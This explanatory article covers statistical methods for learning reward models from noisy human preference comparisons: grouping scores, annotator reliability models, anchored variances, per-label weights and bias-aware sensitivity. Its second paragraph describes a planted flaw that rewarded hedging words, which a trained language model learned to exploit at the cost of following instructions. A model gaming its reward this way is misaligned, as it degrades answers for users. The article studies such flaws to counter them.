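Grouping made every reward model treat equally good answers more equally, but it also made each model worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For GRM, the drop was over 14 percentage points. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that grouping can avoid this drop entirely, but only if true quality comes in distinct levels and the errors in the scores are smaller than half the gap between levels.

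Grouping did help against a flaw they planted. They trained a reward model on data in which a fifth of the comparisons rewarded words like "possibly". A language model trained on the reward model's original scores followed instructions less and less well as it learned to hedge, and one of its answers to a riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly". One trained on the grouped rewards hedged less and kept following instructions.

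With the four reward models from the table, grouping improved the trained language model by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made it worse by that much. Each result averages only three training runs, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. In one case, the average score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after a run collapsed, but the runs varied so much that the fall doesn't count as significant.

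Grouping runs into the coffee drinker's problem, because being within Δ is not a transitive relation. If three answers score 0, 8 and 16 and Δ is 10, the middle answer can share a group with either neighbour, but the outer two are too far apart to share one. If we ignore uncertainty in the scores, the method has to group the middle answer with one neighbour and place it a whole level away from the other. Whole-number rewards also discard the sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0, 50 and 61 become 1, 2 and 3, even though training with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the rewards are.

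The more serious risk is that some small reward gaps matter. If annotators rarely notice the wrong dose in the leaflet summary, grouping may remove the small gap the reward model has learned, and the language model would then get no extra reward for avoiding the error.

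## Estimating reliability from the comparisons themselves

Most preference datasets contain only forced choices, with no ties, response times or lotteries. Developers can still let the noise vary and try to estimate it from the choices. Xing proved that any rewards would fit the data if every pair could have its own sensitivity and default, so a workable method has to restrict how the noise varies. The oldest restriction is that each annotator is equally reliable on every pair she judges.

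### One reliability for each annotator

Two formulas for this are common. Let Δ be the score of x minus the score of y, and let σ(z) stand for the Bradley–Terry curve 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, an annotator reports her Bradley–Terry choice with probability q and the opposite with probability 1 − q:

P(x, y) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ).

The second formula gives her a personal sensitivity β, which multiplies the score difference:

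P(x, y) = σ(βΔ).

Tao Jin and colleagues studied this version in 2020, along with a heterogeneous Thurstone model that replaces the curve with Thurstone's normal one, Φ(βΔ/√2).

Both formulas can describe someone who guesses (q = 0.5 or β = 0) and someone who consistently picks the worse answer (q near 0 or β below 0). They differ most when the gap is large. An annotator with q = 0.8 and another with β = 0.57 both pick the better answer 64% of the time at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 4 the first picks it 79% of the time and the second 91%. The formula with q suits a person who sometimes clicks the wrong button, because it keeps the first annotator's accuracy below 80% however large the gap is. The formula with β suits a person who has trouble telling similar answers apart but notices big differences. When Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, they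 in effect used the first formula with q = 0.95 for everybody.

### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

Developers know neither the scores nor the reliabilities at the start. The usual solution is to alternate, estimating each annotator's reliability from the current scores and then the scores from the current reliabilities. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, derive simple updates for the second formula. With the scores fixed, the new sensitivity is

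β = Σd / (2Σκd²).

The sums run over the annotator's comparisons, and d is the score of the answer she chose minus the score of the one she rejected. The factor κ equals tanh(βd/2) / (2βd), computed with the previous β, or 1/4 if βd is zero.

Suppose she has judged four pairs, each with a current gap of 1, and picked the higher-scoring answer in three. Then Σd is 2 and Σd² is 4. Starting from β = 0, the updates give 1.00, 1.08 and 1.10 and converge to ln 3, where the model predicts that she picks the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. Her β would be 0 if she had picked it in two of the four pairs, and −1.10 if she had picked it in only one.

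The score update weights each comparison by β²κ, so on close pairs a label counts roughly in proportion to β², as in Xing's model. A label from someone with a negative β counts in favour of the answer she rejected.

Fitting a separate β for each person can correct a ranking that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gets wrong. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. A person with a β of 0.45 judges A against B and A against C, and a person with a β of 2.70 judges B against C. The ordinary fit ranks B first. With separate βs, the first person's log-odds are 0.45 for A over B and 0.90 for A over C, so A is twice as far above C as it is above B. This puts A first and B halfway between A and C. The second person's log-odds of 2.70 for B over C then imply that she is six times as sensitive as the first. With enough labels, the model recovers the true values up to a choice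 of zero and unit, provided we know which end of the scale is good.

### Why the direction needs an assumption

The choices alone can't determine which item has the higher score. Suppose Ann picks x over y 73% of the time and Ben picks y over x 73% of the time. Perhaps x is worth 1 more than y, Ann's β is 1 and Ben's is −1, but the choices would be the same if y were worth 1 more and the two βs were swapped. Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves each product βΔ unchanged, so the data are equally likely either way, however many comparisons and annotators there are. The same happens in Crowd-BT if we reverse the sign of every score and replace every q with 1 − q.

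A system trained on the reversed scores would favor the worst answers, so developers must set the direction of the scores by assumption or with outside evidence. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that every annotator's β is positive. This is enough when annotators broadly agree, but it doesn't help with Ann and Ben, because the model can fit either one's choices and treat the other's as guesses. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT instead needs some questions with known answers to set its initial reliabilities.

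In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use the majority to judge which experts are reliable. They call β trust and allow it to be negative. All experts start with the same trust and all rewards start at zero, so the first training step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry step in which the majority determines the direction the rewards move. Trust then rises for experts who agree with the learned rewards and falls below zero for those who consistently disagree with them.

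In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who reversed his preferences, the method found the right direction every time. When the rewards started at large random values instead of zeros, it did so in only 36% of runs, because the initial rewards determined which experts seemed trustworthy. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, the method found the wrong direction in all 200 runs.

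The size of β is also only partly identifiable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the rewards and trusts, up to a choice of zero, unit and direction, if the comparisons link all the clips and shared pairs link all the experts. Their robot experiments don't meet the second condition because no two experts judged the same pair. Most datasets for language models don't meet it either. In such cases, only the shared reward network links one annotator's labels to another's. If that link is weak, an annotator who was given hard pairs looks like an insensitive one.

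### What annotator models gain in practice

The gains are small on data from real crowd workers. Shejole and colleagues used two datasets. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read. They compared the fitted rankings with the people's actual ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

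| Method | Faces, pairs ranked correctly | Passages, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

One reason may be that the creators of the faces dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. Another is that it takes many labels to estimate a person's reliability. The workers who compared passages made about 19 comparisons each. Even if the scores were known exactly and every gap were 1, that many comparisons would determine a β of 1 only to within about 1 either way.

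Xie and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, modelling the differences gives strictly more efficient estimates of the scores than treating all annotators alike. This holds for large samples and a correctly specified model. In Shejole and colleagues' simulations without reversed workers, methods that estimated reliability did best when comparisons were plentiful but lost some accuracy when they were scarce.

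Estimating reliability brings large gains when researchers add bad annotators. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who guessed, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, until these made up 44% of all workers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking became much worse, while the methods that estimated a β for each worker held up best.

In Hosseini and colleagues' main robot experiments, all four experts were simulated, and one was either reversed or guessing. With one reversed expert, their method succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all labels alike, stayed near zero, and a method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half their method's rate. Their method's advantage was smaller when the fourth expert guessed. A consistently reversed expert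 can be more useful than a guesser, because the model can invert the reversed labels. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessers with a reversed expert raised the final reward from 263 to 533, though this is an average of only five runs.

A real annotator might reverse her answers after misreading the instructions, but a quarter of a workforce seems unlikely to do so consistently. The robot results show what the method can do in that case, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with ordinary annotators, who are mostly right and make mistakes at different rates.

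### A variance for each answer

Thurstone's general model gives each option its own standard deviation, so it can describe an answer that everybody finds hard to judge, which a personal β can't. A reward model of this kind outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer. If impressions of the two answers are uncorrelated, the choice probability depends on (r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²).

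Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone don't identify r and s. The predicted choice probabilities stay the same if a constant is added to every r, or if every r and every s is multiplied by the same positive number.

This leaves only the zero and the unit free, which would matter little if annotators compared every answer with many others. But an answer in reward-learning data usually appears in only one comparison. If people pick x over y 69% of the time, the gap between their means could be 0.71 with both standard deviations equal to 1, or 1.58 with standard deviations of 1 and 3. When Fang and colleagues trained such a model on comparisons alone, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one.

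Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These anchor questions correspond to two fixed levels of utility, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that match the shares of people who say yes to each question, so that z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Solving for the two unknowns gives

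s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂),

r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With levels at −1 and 1, an answer that 84% of people call acceptable and 16% call good has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so r = 0 and s = 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2, so the answer is equally good on average but impressions of it vary twice as much. The calculation assumes that everybody means the same thing by "acceptable" and "good", but annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* used a rating scale very differently from one another.

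Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with several labels per comparison, using anchor labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. For one base model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy was 71.7% with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with unanchored variances, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second test, with the same training data, two of the anchored versions were less accurate (56.3% and 58.2%) than Bradley–Terry (59.3%).

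These gains are weak evidence for the variances themselves. The baselines never received the anchor labels, so the improvement may come from the extra information about quality that a strong judge supplied. The anchor labels also can't measure how much people disagree, because they came from a single score for each answer, cut at two fixed levels. Asking many people the two questions would test the idea better but would cost considerably more.

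### A weight for each comparison

An annotator can also be careful on one pair and careless on the next. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give every comparison its own weight w. If the model assigns probability p to the annotator's choice, the weighted probability is

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p).

This is Crowd-BT's formula with a separate q for each label. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses it.

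With one free weight per label, the model could explain away everything it disagreed with. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls, but levels off so that a full reversal has a finite cost. A label that the model agrees with, or only mildly contradicts, keeps a weight of exactly 1. For a stronger contradiction, let t = tanh(z/2), where z is the model's reward gap against the label, measured in units of the typical spread of such gaps. The first update sets the weight to

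w = λ(1 + t) / (2t(1 + λ)),

or to 1 if this is larger. Here λ is the strength of the penalty rather than the price of KL divergence. In their language-model experiment λ was 1.34, so labels kept full weight up to z = 0.85, and a label with z = 2 got a weight of 0.66.

The language-model experiment used about 20,000 comparisons, with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. Each method was measured by its win rate, as scored by a reward model, against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good. Ordinary DPO trained on the corrupted labels averaged 40.7%. The weighted method averaged 54.1%, almost the same as the 54.0% for PLC-DPO, an earlier method that corrects labels individually.

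However, the weighted method found only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and also lowered the weights of 11% to 13% of the unreversed ones. At most half of the labels it flagged had been reversed. In simulations where the reward had the assumed form and only clear-cut pairs were reversed, it found 95% of the reversed labels and flagged under 1% of the others.

With one label per pair, any such method can make a label look suspicious only where the model already predicts a large gap, and even then the model may be wrong instead of the label. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed and we know that the true log-odds in favour of x are 1. If the recorded label is y, the probability that it was reversed is only 23%, because people often pick y when the gap is this small. At log-odds of 3, the probability is 69%.

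### Lower sensitivity where a bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in a judgment from outside the comparisons. One of their examples is the Linda problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about an outspoken philosophy graduate, most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a bias of this kind, and the label's sensitivity becomes

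β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05. Since D depends on the chosen answer, somebody who avoids the trap keeps a high β.

For each question, simulated annotators gave three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. On a dataset covering 29 kinds of bias, a language model trained with the varying β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed or random β, accuracy fell to about 1.7%. On a second dataset, accuracy was 49.2% with the varying β and 9% to 10% with a fixed or random β, but there were only 21 test questions.

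The fixed-β baselines were bound to fail because three labels for the biased answer outweigh one for the correct answer when all labels share the same β. When two scores are equal, each label pushes them apart in proportion to its β, so the correct answer wins only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. In effect, the AI judge's assessment then outweighs a three-to-one majority, and the result depends on whether that assessment is right. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where it did so less than 55% of the time.

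Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was systematically wrong, so here too the direction came from known answers. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend it for errors that psychologists have documented. That defence works for the Linda problem, which has a right answer, but is much weaker when someone weighs a loss more heavily than an equal gain, because they may care more about losses.

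### When the minority is right

Without known answers or an outside judge, a method can measure reliability only as agreement with what the other labels suggest. This measure is misleading when most annotators miss the same error. Suppose a careful annotator agrees with the consensus on 80% of pairs and rejects it on the other 20%, where the summary the others prefer gives a wrong dose and only she has checked it. The others agree with the consensus 95% of the time. If all the fitted gaps are equal, her estimated β is 47% of theirs, and on a close pair her label carries about a fifth as much information as one of theirs.

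If an annotator disagrees with the consensus more often than she agrees, a model with a signed β gives her a negative β and counts her labels as evidence for the opposite answers, even when she is right. This happened in Hosseini and colleagues' runs with three reversed experts, where the one reliable expert ended up with negative trust.

Weighting individual comparisons can remove the limit that dissenting labels place on a wrong score. Suppose four in five annotators prefer the summary with the wrong dose. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit scores it 1.4 higher than the alternative, and the dissenting fifth keep the gap from growing. If their labels get a weight of 0.66, the likelihood is highest when the gap is infinite, because random reversals can then explain all the dissent. Only other limits on training, such as a KL penalty, would stop the gap from growing.

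A learned variance preserves the disagreement, but developers still have to decide how to use it. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by a low quantile of the estimated distribution, which penalises variance, gave better results according to a separate reward model. If the score is the mean minus the standard deviation, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 loses to one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This caution is sensible if the variance reflects possible errors, but if the first answer is hard to judge only because it is technical, the rule selects a worse one.

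The overall accuracy figures for real crowd workers don't show how often this happens, because a method can gain accuracy on pairs where the majority is right and lose it on pairs where the majority is wrong. Developers could measure it by including some pairs with a known error, such as a wrong dose, among the ordinary ones. The error should be well hidden, because easy test questions catch people who guess but not people who skim. Developers could also ask an expert to check comparisons that receive a low weight. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with 10% of labels reversed, that would mean checking roughly 2,500 of the 20,000 comparisons, most of which were already labeled correctly.
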